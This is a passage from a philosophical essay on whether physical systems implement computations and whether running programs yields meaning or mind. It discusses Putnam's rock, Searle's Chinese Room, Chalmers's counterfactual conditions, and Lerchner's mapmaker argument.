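The gate is physically the same in the second and third tables. Both labellings are much better than the rock's because they hold for every combination of inputs the gate can receive. Fresco and colleagues conclude that it is indeterminate which of the two functions the gate computes. In their view, though, only the naming of the voltages is a free choice. A claim about which input voltages produce which output voltages is a scientific hypothesis that measurements can refute.

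For some devices, the choice of labelling makes no difference to what they compute. A gate that turns high into low and low into high computes NOT under both labellings. Logicians call a function self-dual if it stays the same when 0 and 1 change places throughout its table. Any circuit built entirely from self-dual parts is self-dual, but a circuit can be self-dual even if its parts are not. An example is the unit that adds a single column of a binary sum, which takes two digits and a carry and gives a digit and a carry. Given 1, 1 and carry 0, it gives digit 0 and carry 1. With the labels exchanged, the inputs are 0, 0 and carry 1, and the outputs are digit 1 and carry 0, which is also correct. Engineers usually build this unit from gates that are not self-dual, such as the one in the tables, so the labelling can change what the parts compute without changing what the whole computes.

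### Putnam's proof

In the gate example, the division into high and low voltages stays fixed. Putnam, who had by then turned against computational theories of mind, let the grouping of physical states vary too. In an appendix to his book *Representation and Reality* (1988), he offered a proof that every ordinary open system implements every inputless finite automaton. A finite automaton has a limited number of states and a table that gives the next state for each. It is inputless if nothing from outside can alter its course. A system is open if outside influences, such as light and gravity, can reach it. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, goes through the proof, which runs roughly as follows:

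1. Take any open system, such as a rock, and any period, such as 12:00 to 12:07.
2. The rock is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because radiation from natural clocks keeps changing it.
3. Divide the period into seven one-minute intervals. Let s1 be the set of all the total states that the rock passes through in the first minute, s2 the set for the second minute, and so on. By step 2, no state belongs to two of these sets.
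4. Take an automaton that alternates between two states, A and B. Over seven steps it goes through ABABABA.
5. Let the rock be in state *a* whenever it is in s1, s3, s5 or s7, and in state *b* whenever it is in s2, s4 or s6.
6. Map *a* onto A and *b* onto B.

| Minute | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set of physical states | s1 | s2 | s3 | s4 | s5 | s6 | s7 |
| Group | a | b | a | b | a | b | a |
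| State of the automaton | A | B | A | B | A | B | A |

The rock now goes through the automaton's states in the right order. The method works for any other inputless automaton. For one that cycles through A, B and C, the first group would be s1, s4 and s7. For one that models seven minutes of a brain's activity, the sequence would be far longer and the intervals far shorter, but the grouping would be no harder in principle.

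The states in s1 and s3 need have nothing in common except that the proof requires an A at both times. Whoever makes the groups must already know the rock's history. Copeland objected to this in 1996. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his view is that someone with a genuine computational description fixes the mapping first and then uses the computation to generate the later states, whereas Putnam's method fixes the computation first and then cuts up the physical history to fit. At 12:07 the automaton's table gives B as the next state, but nobody can tell which physical states will count as B until someone has seen what the rock does next, so the mapping can't be used to predict anything about the rock.

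If the proof worked, it would be disastrous for computational theories of mind. *Computation, Implementation, Cognition* points out that if a complex enough functional organisation is sufficient for a mind, the rock would have one. A single human brain would also implement infinitely many organisations at once, each making up a different mind.

Putnam extended the argument to automata with inputs and outputs. He accepted that a rock can't implement these, since it lacks the right inputs and outputs. But he argued that any system with the right input-output behaviour implements every automaton that has that behaviour, whatever the system is like inside. Functionalism would then amount to behaviourism, the view that having a mind is only being disposed to behave in certain ways.

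### Searle's wall and the argument behind it

Searle reached a similar result with a much simpler argument in his 1990 presidential address. He claimed that the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word-processing program, because some pattern of molecular movements in the wall had the same structure as the program. He added that a big enough wall would be running every program, including any that the brain runs. Unlike Putnam, he did not construct the pattern, and he thought that a tighter definition of computation that required causal relations among program states could probably exclude the wall.

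He rested his case on a different argument, which does not need the wall:

1. Computation is, by its standard definition, the manipulation of symbols.
2. No physical feature makes something a symbol, or makes two things instances of the same symbol.
3. So nobody discovers computation in the physics of a system; people assign it to the system.
4. So nobody could discover that the brain, or anything else, is intrinsically a digital computer.

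Searle supports premise 2 by comparing computers with carburettors. A carburettor can be brass or steel, but it has to produce a particular physical effect, so it can't be made of pigeons. A computer can be made of anything whose states somebody can treat as 0s and 1s, such as cogs, water pipes or, in an example he takes from Zenon Pylyshyn, trained pigeons. He thinks the claim that the brain is a digital computer has no clear sense, rather than being false, because there is no physical fact for it to describe.

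He allows one case in which a program runs whether or not anyone outside interprets it. A person who consciously works through a long division is following the rules, which explains what the person writes, whereas an electronic calculator only behaves as if it were following them. In his view, theorists who describe the brain as a computer tacitly imagine a little person inside it who reads the symbols.

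Step 3 can mean several things. Preston, in *From Observer-Relativity to Assignment-Dependence*, points out that observing an electronic device does not change what it computes, and that a property can be objective even if physics does not study it, as with a heart's function of pumping blood. Yet he thinks Searle has noticed something important, which is that at the lowest level of any digital computer, somebody must have assigned 0 and 1 to two kinds of physical state, and either assignment would work. Preston compares this to money. Whether a piece of paper is currency is an objective matter, but it depends on what some central bank once did.

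Preston's version works well for laptops, since their engineers made the assignment long ago, but it would be a strange basis for pain. Suppose an accident produced a machine physically identical to one from a factory. Nobody would have assigned anything to its voltages, so on Preston's version it would not be computing. On a computational theory of mind, the factory machine could then be in pain while its physical copy felt nothing.

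Searle also makes a concession that limits what his argument can show. He agrees that scientists could find a pattern of events in the brain with the same structure as a running program, much as they could find natural objects shaped like chairs. He denies only that the pattern would be functioning as a computation, just as nothing functions as a chair until someone uses it as one. A computational functionalist could accept this and say that the pattern, with its causal connections, is what matters for the mind, whether or not it deserves the name "computation". Searle would answer that a pattern has no causal powers beyond those of the material it occurs in, so it cannot explain how brains produce experience. That is a serious objection, but it is an objection to the transfer premise. It grants that the pattern is there to be found. (Alexander Lerchner's more recent argument, that physical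 events become symbols only when a "mapmaker" sorts them, belongs to the same family.)

### What the system would have done

Chalmers answers both Putnam and Searle by strengthening condition (ii) of the simple mapping account. He requires that if the system *were* in a state that maps onto s1, however it got there, it *would* go into one that maps onto s2. A single occasion on which the right state followed is not enough. Putnam's rock does not meet this counterfactual condition. If a cloud had covered the sun at 12:03, the rock might have gone into a physical state that belongs to neither group. Putnam argued that the rock's state in one minute determines its state in the next, but to show this he also had to assume the outside conditions during that next minute.

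The rock also fails to match the parts of the automaton's table that the run did not use. Suppose the table also sends C to D and D to C. The sequence ABABABA contains no C, so the proof does not show that the rock would go into D if it were in C. Chalmers concludes that Putnam matched the rock only to a trace, the series of states in a single run, and not to the automaton itself.

He then shows how to get round these objections. Suppose a system contains a clock and a dial. The clock is a part that reliably goes through a series of states whatever happens around it, and the dial is a part that stays in whichever position someone puts it. Let the clock's successive states count as A, B, A, B and so on when the dial is at position 1, and as C, D, C, D and so on when it is at position 2. The dial is in fact at 1, but if it had been at 2, the system would have gone reliably from C to D. Every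 system with a clock and a dial therefore implements every inputless automaton, including its counterfactual transitions (apart from a technicality about the clock's last state). Many ordinary objects have both parts, since marks on a rock would do for a dial.

Chalmers takes this to show that inputless automata are too simple to specify a mind. They can go only one way from any given state, whereas a person would have acted differently if things around them had been different. But adding inputs helps less than one might expect. One device might print 0 whatever number it receives, while another works out whether the number is prime and then prints 0 either way. If the first device has a dial and keeps a record of all its inputs, it implements the same automaton as the second. For any sequence of inputs, someone can map the state of the record onto the stage that the prime-tester would have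 reached.

His solution is to require structure inside each state. In what he calls a combinatorial state automaton, each state is a list of substates, [S1, S2, ..., Sn], and the table gives the next value of each substate as a function of the whole list and any inputs. To implement such an automaton, a system must have a separate physical region for each item on the list, and the counterfactuals must hold for every combination of substates and inputs.

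This rules out a lot, as a small example shows. Suppose an automaton has two cells, each holding 0 or 1, which swap their contents at every step. Suppose also that the cells correspond to the left and right halves of a rock, which do not affect each other. When the left half is in a physical state L1, which counts as 0, its next state is always L2. The swap requires L2 to count as whatever the right half counted as before, which could be 0 or 1. But L2 can have only one label, so no grouping of the rock's physical states into 0s and 1s will work.

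Somebody could still assign the labels arbitrarily if each part of the system kept a complete record of the previous states of all the parts, because every combination would then lead to a new physical state that could take whatever label was needed. Chalmers calculates that with three parts, the records triple in length at each step, so after 100 steps they are about 5 × 10^47 times as long as at the start. A model of a brain would have far more parts, and the system would outgrow the universe within a fraction of a second of the brain's life, so no real rock or wall could be such a system.

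Chalmers admits that the definition is imperfect. It still counts those impossibly large systems as implementations, although they seem to lack the right causal structure, and he leaves it to others to find the condition that would exclude them. The definition may also be too strict. Ordinary computers use virtual memory, which moves a stored value between physical locations as space becomes free, so an item on the list may have no fixed region of its own. This matters because a computer model of a brain would probably be stored that way. Chalmers suggests that a two-stage definition could handle such cases, in which the machine implements a more complicated automaton that tracks the locations, and that automaton is mathematically related to the simpler one.

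A more basic objection is that experience may not depend on counterfactuals at all. Suppose one machine meets all of Chalmers's conditions for a model of a person with toothache. A second machine goes through exactly the same physical events for a minute, but the connections that carry no signal during that minute have been cut. With different input, the second machine would have behaved differently from the first, so it does not implement the automaton. Yet it is hard to believe that cutting unused connections could remove the pain. Tim Maudlin raised this problem in 1989, and Chalmers acknowledges it in a note but does not try to solve it.

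In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) argues against Chalmers using a weaker claim than Putnam's, that over a finite period every open system implements the trace of an automaton's run. If only actual events matter to experience, a trace may be enough for pain, and the rock is again a candidate for feeling it. Chalmers maintains that a videotape of his life would go through the same sequence of states without being a cognitive system. This is convincing about thinking, which surely involves being able to respond to new circumstances, but less so about feeling, since a pain seems fully present at the time, whatever might have happened instead.

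### What the parts are for

Chalmers accepts that every physical system implements some automaton, even if only a trivial one with a single state. Gualtiero Piccinini disagrees. In his mechanistic account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, a computing system is a mechanism whose parts have functions, as the parts of a digestive system do. One of the system's functions must be to process states according to a rule that depends only on differences between the states, not on what they are made of. Piccinini writes in *Does Every Physical System Compute?* that only special kinds of systems compute in any interesting sense, including digital computers and perhaps brains. A rock does not compute, because it has no parts with such functions.

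The mechanistic account can also explain mistakes. If a calculator with a faulty chip gives 13 for 7 + 5, most people would say it has miscalculated. This is hard to explain by causal structure alone, because the faulty calculator correctly computes some other function. Piccinini can say it has miscalculated because it has failed to do what it is for.

This advantage requires objective facts about what things are for. If a part has its function only because somebody uses it that way, which program the system runs again depends on an observer, as Searle argued. If the function comes from natural selection or a designer, an accidental copy of a brain would raise the same difficulty as the accidental computer did for Preston.

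A gate's function doesn't obviously settle whether it computes AND or OR either. An engineer can specify that the gate should turn two high voltages into a high one and any other pair into a low one, and this specification fits both tables. Joe Dewhurst proposed identifying a computation by the physical properties involved, such as the particular voltages, so that there is no need to assign numerals to them. But Fresco and colleagues object that an electrical AND gate and a hydraulic one would then compute different functions, as would two electrical gates that ran on different voltages. The argument from brain description would then fail, because it requires a silicon machine to perform the same computation as a brain made of cells.

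Piccinini has since developed another account with Neal Anderson, which a commentary, *Mapping Robustly Mechanisms Out*, finds surprisingly far from the mechanistic one. In their robust mapping account, a physical state must carry exactly as much information about the course of the computation as the computational state it maps onto. Putnam's groups fail this test. Someone who knows only that the rock in the sun is in state 0 can't tell whether this is the first 0 or the second, but someone who knows that its temperature is T+2 can. *Introductory Remarks on the Physical Signature of Computation* presents the condition as a filter against the arbitrary groupings behind both Putnam's result and the indeterminacy of computation. The condition does seem to identify what is wrong with Putnam's mapping of the rock. But both labellings of the gate use the same two groups of voltages, and swapping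 the names doesn't change how much anyone can infer from a voltage. So the condition, at least on its own, gives no reason to prefer AND to OR.

### What the device is doing

If nothing inside the gate determines whether it computes AND or OR, perhaps its surroundings do. Suppose a small robot has two light sensors connected through the gate to a motor. Each sensor produces a high voltage when lit, and the motor runs when it receives a high voltage. The robot moves only when both sensors are lit, so we would naturally explain its movement by saying that the gate computes AND. If we then swap in sensors that produce a low voltage when lit and a motor that runs on a low voltage, the robot moves when at least one sensor is lit, and we would explain this by saying that the same gate computes OR.

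Oron Shagrir has argued from cases of this kind for twenty-five years. His *On Egan's Conception of Computation* describes two scenarios in which a device's gate has the same causal organisation, but OR explains the device's movement in one and AND explains it in the other. He holds that what a system computes depends partly on the task it performs and on how its states relate to things outside it, and that a computational theory has to include that interpretation.

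Frances Egan, whose theory Shagrir was discussing, replied in *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir* that the outside facts are causal and not semantic. They concern how voltages at the sensors affect behaviour, and nobody needs to add that a voltage represents light. Her reply fits the robot well, since its wiring explains all of its movements. It also suits the realisation premise, because wiring does not depend on an observer. But both answers rely on facts outside the gate, and it is unclear how far outside one has to look.

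That question becomes awkward when the system is a mind. A person dreaming of a toothache uses neither their eyes nor most of their muscles. If their experience depends on what their brain computes, and what it computes depends on its connections to the world, then rewiring the nerves to their arms while they slept might change the dream. Chalmers discusses the related case of a person who is blind, deaf and paralysed. He moves the boundary inwards, so that signals in the optic nerve or the visual cortex count as the inputs. This avoids the problem, but it leaves out most of the surroundings that were supposed to determine which labelling is correct.

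### Rival labellings and the realisation premise

The replies to Putnam do not show that every system runs exactly one program. In *The Indeterminacy of Computation*, Copeland and Shagrir (2026) describe the indeterminacy that remains, where a fixed physical system potentially computes several functions and there is no fact of the matter about which it actually computes. Some of these cases involve more than swapping 0 and 1. In *On Two Different Kinds of Computational Indeterminacy*, Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir separate the question of how to interpret computational states from the prior question of how to group physical states into computational ones.

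A device with three voltage levels shows that physics can also leave open how to group physical states. Its output is low when both inputs are low, high when both are high, and medium in every other case. If high counts as 1 and low as 0, the device computes AND when medium is grouped with low, and OR when medium is grouped with high. Both groupings are simple, can be made without knowing the device's history, and support the counterfactuals for all nine combinations of inputs. Peter Godfrey-Smith has proposed that grouped states should be physically similar, but this does not settle the choice, since medium is next to both low and high. Chalmers doubts that there is an objective difference between natural and unnatural groupings that could settle it.

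Philosophers disagree about how much of this matters for minds. Fresco and colleagues do not regard indeterminacy as a problem. They speculate that brains exploit it by using one structure of neurons for several tasks, each of which draws on a different computation. But neuroscientists cannot then explain an animal's behaviour by one computation until they have excluded the others, for example by looking at what neighbouring cells do. *From Computational Indeterminacy to the Causal Relevance of Mental Content* (2026) even uses indeterminacy to defend the everyday idea that what our thoughts are about affects what we do.

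Chalmers accepts that a system can implement many automata at once, and thinks this is harmless as long as the system does not implement all of them. If a computer ran two programs that were each sufficient for a mind, he would expect two minds, and he suggests assigning a mind to a system together with an automaton, not to the system alone. Two minds are plausible when the programs occupy different parts of the memory, but harder to accept if they arise from two groupings of the same neurons in one head, with neither mind aware of the other. Nobody has proved or ruled out that a brain allows two such groupings at the level of detail that matters for minds.

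Swapping the names is much less worrying. The AND table and the OR table describe the same pattern of causes in the gate and differ only in which voltage is called 1. If a mind depends on that pattern, the choice of name makes no difference to it. Shagrir could object that the pattern alone does not explain what a system achieves, but he would then have to show that having an experience is an achievement the pattern leaves unexplained.

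On the simple mapping account, the realisation premise undermines the argument from brain description. Rocks would run the description too, so anyone who added the transfer premise would have to conclude that rocks have human minds. On a stricter account such as Chalmers's, an ordinary computer can satisfy the premise but a rock can't, because engineers build computers so that each part would respond correctly even to states and inputs that may never occur.

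The premise is still too strong if read literally, as a claim about the symbols themselves, because physics does not determine whether a voltage is a 1 or a 0. But a machine's parts can have a pattern of causal relations that matches the pattern in the description, whoever looks at it. If the argument is repaired this way, the transfer premise must be changed so that the mental states come with the causal pattern and not with the symbols people use to describe it.

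## Whether running symbols gives them meaning

A woman's belief that it is raining would be about the rain even if nobody else ever learned of it. The digits on a calculator are about twelve apples only because a shopper takes them that way. Philosophers call the belief's kind of meaning original and the calculator's kind derived. Suppose a computer has the same pattern of causal relations as the woman's brain. If a computer's states can have only derived meaning, the transfer premise is false of beliefs and of every other mental state that is about something.

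### The Chinese Room

The best-known argument that running a program cannot produce original meaning is the Chinese Room. Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, aimed it at programs that Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale had written to answer questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burnt, and he storms out without paying. Most readers will conclude, without being told, that he did not eat it. Schank's programs could reach the same answer using stored information about restaurants, and some people in AI held that the programs literally understood the stories.

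Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room. People outside pass him three batches of Chinese writing, with rules in English for matching characters by shape and handing certain characters back. He doesn't know that they call the three batches "a script", "a story" and "questions", the characters he returns "answers", and the rules "a program". He becomes so good at following the rules that nobody could tell his answers from a native speaker's. He also answers questions in English about English stories. From outside, his answers in the two languages are equally good, but he understands only the English ones.

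Ten years later, in *Scientific American*, Searle set out the argument in steps:

1. Programs are formal. Their rules identify symbols by shape alone (syntax).
2. Minds have contents. Thoughts are about things (semantics).
3. Syntax by itself neither amounts to semantics nor is enough to produce it.
4. So running a program is not enough for having a mind.

The room is meant to support step 3. Searle has everything the program could give a computer, and he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. A better program would not help, since he could also follow it without understanding Chinese.

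Searle denies only that anything could think *solely because* it runs a certain program. He accepts that machines can think, because brains are machines. He thinks a manufactured machine with neurons enough like ours would think too, and one with a different chemistry might. He also accepts that a digital computer can think, since he uses the term so loosely that it includes people.

Searle also answers the claim that brains and computers both process information. Computers don't process information if doing so includes knowing what the information is about. If it doesn't include that, stomachs and rainstorms process information too, and the comparison shows nothing about minds. Hanson's definition of a signal processor excludes rainstorms, because nothing designed them to relate inputs to outputs. But a thermostat meets his definition, and showing that it has any idea of temperature would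 take a further argument.

### Water pipes arranged like neurons

Researchers at Berkeley and MIT gave Searle a reply that closely resembles the argument from brain description. Suppose a machine's program simulates the firing of neurons at the synapses (the junctions where neurons affect one another) in the brain of a Chinese speaker reading the stories and answering questions, rather than using stored facts about restaurants. If we deny that this machine understands Chinese, they asked, wouldn't we have to deny that the speaker does? They saw no difference between the two at the level of the synapses.

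Searle remarked that this was an odd reply for defenders of AI to make, since they had hoped to understand the mind without studying the brain, much as people can understand a program without studying the hardware. That was a fair criticism of much AI research in 1980, but it does not apply to the argument from brain description, which starts from the brain.

Searle's main answer replaces the computer with a man who knows no Chinese and operates a large system of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse in a Chinese speaker's brain. When Chinese characters arrive, he looks up in an English rulebook which valves to open and close. After all the right "firings", the answer comes out at the far end. Neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, and Searle finds it absurd to suppose that they understand it together. He adds that the man could in principle memorise the layout and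 work all the valves in his imagination. Searle concludes that the simulation copies the wrong thing about the brain, because it has the formal structure of the sequence of firings but lacks the brain's causal properties, in particular its ability to produce states that are about something.

Much depends on what "formal structure" covers. A printed list of the firings has the structure of the sequence, and nobody thinks the list understands Chinese. But the pipes have more structure than the list. Suppose a neuron fires when at least two of its three neighbours fire. In the plumbing, the corresponding valve opens when at least two of three others are open, and would stay shut if only one were. The man makes this happen by checking the valves, following his rulebook and turning the valve by hand, but a plumber could replace him with tanks that tip over when water arrives from at least two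 of their three inlets, and the system would then run by itself. Either version could meet Chalmers's conditions for running the same computation as the brain, so a functionalist can't dismiss the pipes as a mere list.

Searle would not be persuaded, because he thinks a program's only causal power is to bring about its own next stage. A functionalist, who defines mental states by their causal roles, can accept this and deny that it is a criticism. The two sides can therefore agree about everything the pipes do and disagree only about whether it is enough for a mind, which is a disagreement about the transfer premise.

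Searle argues against that premise by saying that it seems absurd for plumbing to understand Chinese. But our sense of what is absurd may be unreliable here. If a brain has a hundred trillion synapses and each passes on one signal per second, a man who turns one valve per second would need about three million years to reproduce one second of the speaker's brain activity. Nobody can picture such a system, let alone judge how it would seem to us if it ran fast enough to hold a conversation.

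The same reaction would also seem to rule out minds in brains. In 1714 Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz imagined walking around inside a thinking machine the size of a mill. He wrote that he would find parts pushing one another and nothing that explained a perception. A visitor to an enlarged brain would find salty fluid and charged atoms. Searle can reply that we each know from our own case that brains produce understanding, while nobody has evidence of this kind about pipes. This difference matters because it means we need a reason to believe that pipes can have minds, but it does not show that they can't.

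Searle's appeal to causal powers does not close this gap. If the relevant powers are whatever it takes to produce mental states, saying that the pipes lack them only repeats that the pipes have no mental states. Searle himself calls it trivial that anything with a mind must have causal powers equal to the brain's. To turn this into an argument, he would have to name a power that neurons have and pipes lack, and show that understanding depends on it. He leaves this to empirical research, and compares it to finding out whether photosynthesis could work without chlorophyll.

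Still, someone who accepts the transfer premise for any system with the brain's causal pattern has to accept that a large enough system of pipes, run for long enough, would understand Chinese and could presumably feel pain.

Searle's critics imagine a brain simulator inside a robot that behaves exactly like a human being. He agrees that it would be rational, and even irresistible, to think that the robot had a mind, as long as we knew nothing more about it. Once we learned that a formal program accounted for its behaviour, he thinks, we would regard it as an ingenious dummy. Dogs and apes are different, he argues, because we can't make sense of their behaviour without crediting them with mental states, and we can see that they are made of stuff like ours. But neuroscientists may one day explain everything a dog does in terms of cells and chemistry, without mentioning its beliefs. If that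 wouldn't show that dogs have no beliefs, it is unclear why a similar explanation should show that the robot has none, and the contrast then rests entirely on what the two are made of.

### The man and the whole system

Another reply from Berkeley is that Searle was wrong to look for understanding in the man alone. The man is only one part of a system that also includes the rulebook, the scratch paper and the stock of characters, and on this view the whole system understands Chinese.

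In response, Searle has the man memorise the rules and characters and do all the work in his head. The man can even work outdoors. Everything in the system is now in him, and he still doesn't understand Chinese. Searle infers that the system doesn't understand it either, because the system is just a part of him.

This inference needs a further assumption, since something can go on in part of a person without the person knowing it. Suppose a woman memorises the rule for every position on Dyer's football field and imagines all the hands going up and down. She would arrive at the correct binary sum but might have no idea that she had added anything. Her ignorance does not show that no addition took place. Understanding may differ from addition in this respect, but that would have to be argued for.

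Searle argues against the systems reply that the part of the man that handles English knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the part that handles Chinese knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle". A defender of the systems reply can object that this describes what the *man* knows about the characters. If someone asked the system in Chinese what a hamburger was, it would describe the meat and the bun. A native speaker would do the same, although she knows nothing about the firing patterns in her brain that produce her answer. Searle responds that correct answers can't settle the matter, because the dispute is about whether they are enough for understanding. He sees no other reason to suppose there is a second mind in the man.

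For a program like Schank's, that is a strong response. But the brain simulator gives the same answers as a brain that understands Chinese and also shares that brain's causal organisation, which is another reason to think the system understands. This reason will persuade only people who already find functionalism plausible, but it does not rest on behaviour alone.

Searle also warns that the systems reply would give minds to stomachs, because at some level of description a stomach processes information and runs any number of programs. That would be a serious problem on the simple mapping account of computation, but it is much less serious on a stricter one. A stomach's parts do not affect one another in anything like the way a Chinese speaker's neurons do, so a functionalist who requires that kind of organisation can deny that stomachs understand anything.

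So the man's ignorance of Chinese does not prove that the system is ignorant of it, and the Chinese Room does not establish step 3. But pointing to the system doesn't refute step 3 either, because it only identifies something that might understand Chinese, without showing that it does.

### Cameras, arms and grounded symbols

Perhaps the room lacks understanding because it has no contact with hamburgers. Some researchers at Yale suggested putting the computer inside a robot, with a television camera to see with and limbs to move about and hammer nails. They thought such a robot, unlike Schank's computer, would genuinely understand.

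Searle replied that this gives up the claim he was attacking, since it adds causal relations with the outside world to the manipulation of symbols. He seems right about that. If meaning depends on sensing and acting, a brain emulation running in a sealed box might have states that resemble a belief about rain but have no connection with any rain. Defenders of emulation would have to give it sensors or argue that the original brain's past encounters with rain provide enough of a connection.

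Searle then puts himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese characters he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he hands back move the robot's legs, but he doesn't know this. He is still matching shapes, and he concludes that the robot has no mental states at all. As before, he infers that the whole system doesn't understand from the fact that the man inside it doesn't.

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad developed the robot idea further in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990). He asked readers to imagine learning Chinese as a first language from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. Every definition would lead only to more characters, never to the things they stand for. He proposed connecting some symbols directly to the senses. The system would keep analogue copies of the patterns that objects produce on its sensors, and would learn which features distinguish, say, horses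 from everything else. It would then attach the symbol "horse" to that category. If it had learned "stripes" in the same way, it could be told that a zebra is a horse with stripes, and could then recognise the first zebra it saw.

Harnad accepted that the Chinese Room refutes the view that manipulating symbols is enough for a mind, but he thought a robot with grounded symbols was immune to the argument. Searle can do everything a program does because a program can run on anything, including Searle, but this isn't true of sensing. Suppose the robot's camera is pointed at a horse. If Searle receives only the characters the camera produces, he isn't doing everything the robot does, and if he does the sensing as well, he sees the horse.

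That is a good reason to think Searle can't use the room to prove that the robot lacks understanding, but it doesn't show that the robot understands anything. A machine might sort horses from cows, and even recognise its first zebra, without having any subjective experience.

Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, side with Searle. They argue that the chain from the world through the robot's sensors and processor to its motors consists entirely of physical signals. They borrow the philosopher Ernst Cassirer's distinction between signals, which produce effects, as 5 volts does in a circuit, and symbols, which have meanings. On their view, however engineers combine signals, they will only get more signals. But light entering a human eye also sets off a chain of physical signals, through the retina and the visual cortex to the muscles of the hand. If such a chain rules out meaning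 in the robot, something else must account for meaning in the person. Bishop and Nasuto think it is the way living things organise and maintain themselves through metabolism. That may be true, but it is a separate claim about organisms, and the distinction between signals and symbols does not establish it.

### The luminous room

Paul and Patricia Churchland challenged step 3 of Searle's argument in the same issue of *Scientific American* in which he set out the steps. They invented a parallel argument against James Clerk Maxwell's theory that light consists of electromagnetic waves:

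1. Electricity and magnetism are forces.
2. The essential property of light is luminance.
3. Forces by themselves neither amount to luminance nor are enough to produce it.
4. So electricity and magnetism are not enough to produce light.

To support step 3, a critic of Maxwell waves a magnet about in a dark room. According to Maxwell's theory, this produces electromagnetic waves, yet the room stays dark. Visible light oscillates about 5 × 10^14 times a second, while a person can wave an arm perhaps five times a second, so the waves are about a hundred trillion times too slow to see. They are also far too weak. The Churchlands thought Searle's step 3 was no better supported than the critic's. They argued that it looks obvious because of one badly chosen example, and that only a developed science of the mind could show whether it is true. They still doubted that rule-following programs would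 ever produce a mind, and expected more from machines built like networks of neurons.

Searle answered that the analogy fails because light depends on physical causes. Electromagnetic waves have physical properties, so researchers could discover what waves of a given frequency do. But anything can serve as a 0 or a 1, so the symbols have no physical properties of their own for further research to discover.

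This is a good answer to anyone who claims that symbols in the abstract produce minds. But a running computer is as physical as a moving magnet. If the claim is about the causal pattern among the computer's voltages, researchers might learn something about what that pattern produces. The Churchlands' analogy doesn't show what they would find, because Maxwell could calculate the speed of light from his equations, whereas nobody has a theory from which to calculate that a certain causal pattern understands Chinese.

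### Lerchner's mapmaker

Alexander Lerchner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks that arguments like Searle's depend too heavily on intuitions about what a computer seems to lack. Lerchner (2026), in *The Abstraction Fallacy*, starts from the question of where the abstract states of a computation come from. (His paper carries a disclaimer that its conclusions are not Google DeepMind's, according to PPC Land's *Google DeepMind researcher argues AI can never be conscious* (2026).) His argument has four steps:

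1. Implementation needs a mapping from physical states to the states of a computation, as on the simple mapping account.
2. Physics does not supply the whole mapping. A transistor can settle into a stable state, such as holding at 5 volts, without anyone's help. Lerchner calls this discretisation. Assigning stable states to a finite set of symbols chosen in advance, such as 0 and 1, is a different process, which he calls alphabetisation.
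3. Only an agent with experiences can alphabetise. The abstract states are concepts, and an agent forms a concept such as "red" by picking out what many experiences of red have in common. Lerchner calls this agent the mapmaker.
4. So computation presupposes experience and cannot be what produces it.

He illustrates step 2 with a voltage that rises from 2.0 to 2.1 volts. The physical state has changed but the computation has not, because the mapmaker treats both voltages as the same symbol. He infers that the course of the computation depends on the mapmaker's rules and not on the physics. To support step 3, he considers programs that sort data into clusters without being told what to look for. Such a program might group all the red things together, but he thinks that without an experience of red, it has found only a statistical regularity and not a concept.

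Functionalists usually hold that physics gives rise to computation, which gives rise to consciousness. Lerchner argues that physics gives rise to consciousness, consciousness to concepts, and concepts to computation. He thinks that making a program more complex can't reverse this order, because the program would have to create the agent whose work it already depends on. He does not claim that only living things can be conscious. He argues that if an artificial system were ever conscious, it would be because of its physical makeup, regardless of the program it ran.

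### Whether anyone has to draw the map

Step 3 depends on what an abstract state is. Lerchner's examples are "Pain" and "Red", but in the theory of computation an abstract state need not be about anything. State s of the Turing machine that turned three 1s into four was only a place in a table. Alphabetisation therefore combines two kinds of interpretation, labelling and giving meaning. Giving meaning may well require a mind. But a functionalist who thinks minds arise from causal organisation only needs it to be a physical fact which physical states belong to which types.

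Which voltages count as the same symbol depends largely on how the circuit behaves. In a well-made digital circuit, a gate that receives 2.0 volts and a gate that receives 2.1 volts give almost the same output, and the difference soon disappears. An engineer who counts the two voltages as one symbol relies on their having the same effects. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (Ma and Kanai, 2026) makes a similar point about transistors. Once engineers have specified which voltages count as high, whether such a voltage opens a gate, stores a memory or changes what the circuit does later depends on the device.

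Besides stable states, the functionalist needs the causal pattern and the counterfactuals that Chalmers requires. A row of ordinary light switches has stable states, but none of the switches affects the others. Ma and Kanai similarly require that the pattern show up when someone intervenes on the system, and that the relevant property stay the same however anyone relabels the system's variables. They propose these as necessary conditions and do not claim that a system that meets them is conscious. Lerchner grants the stable states, and the rest of what Ma and Kanai require is also physical, so none of it needs a mapmaker.

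The harder problem is how finely to divide the physical states, as the device with three voltage levels showed. Ma and Kanai accept that labels are arbitrary, but they think experiments constrain the choice of variables, because a bad choice leads to false predictions about what an intervention will do. They hope the system's own dynamics can determine the level of detail. One proposed measure is effective information, which is higher at levels where setting the system's present state tells us more about its next one. Researchers would still have to show that the level with the highest score is the one that matters for minds.

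Bishop and Nasuto, who defend Lerchner, say that physical facts alone do not determine how to divide a system into states or where to draw its boundary. That may be true, but physical facts do not determine exactly where a mountain ends either, and mountains existed before anyone drew their boundaries. To support Lerchner's conclusion, Bishop and Nasuto would have to show that the causal organisation itself, and not just the description of it, depends on somebody's choices.

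Alex Bogdan raises a different objection to step 3. He says Lerchner treats having a genuine concept as already requiring phenomenal consciousness, which "risks deciding the issue by definition". (The remark appears in *Computation Enables Action*, a post on the forum LessWrong that builds on Bogdan's response.) The objection seems correct. Lerchner denies that the clustering program has a concept of red because it has no experience of red. That argument gives no reason to reject the view that concepts don't require experience, or the view that the right organisation would produce experience.

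Even if step 3 were true, step 4 would not follow. Biologists have to digest food to be alive to describe digestion, but digestion does not depend on biologists. Lerchner would say that computation is different because it *is* a description. The functionalist can accept this use of the word "computation", as with Searle's chair-shaped objects, and say that minds depend on the causal organisation that computer scientists describe.

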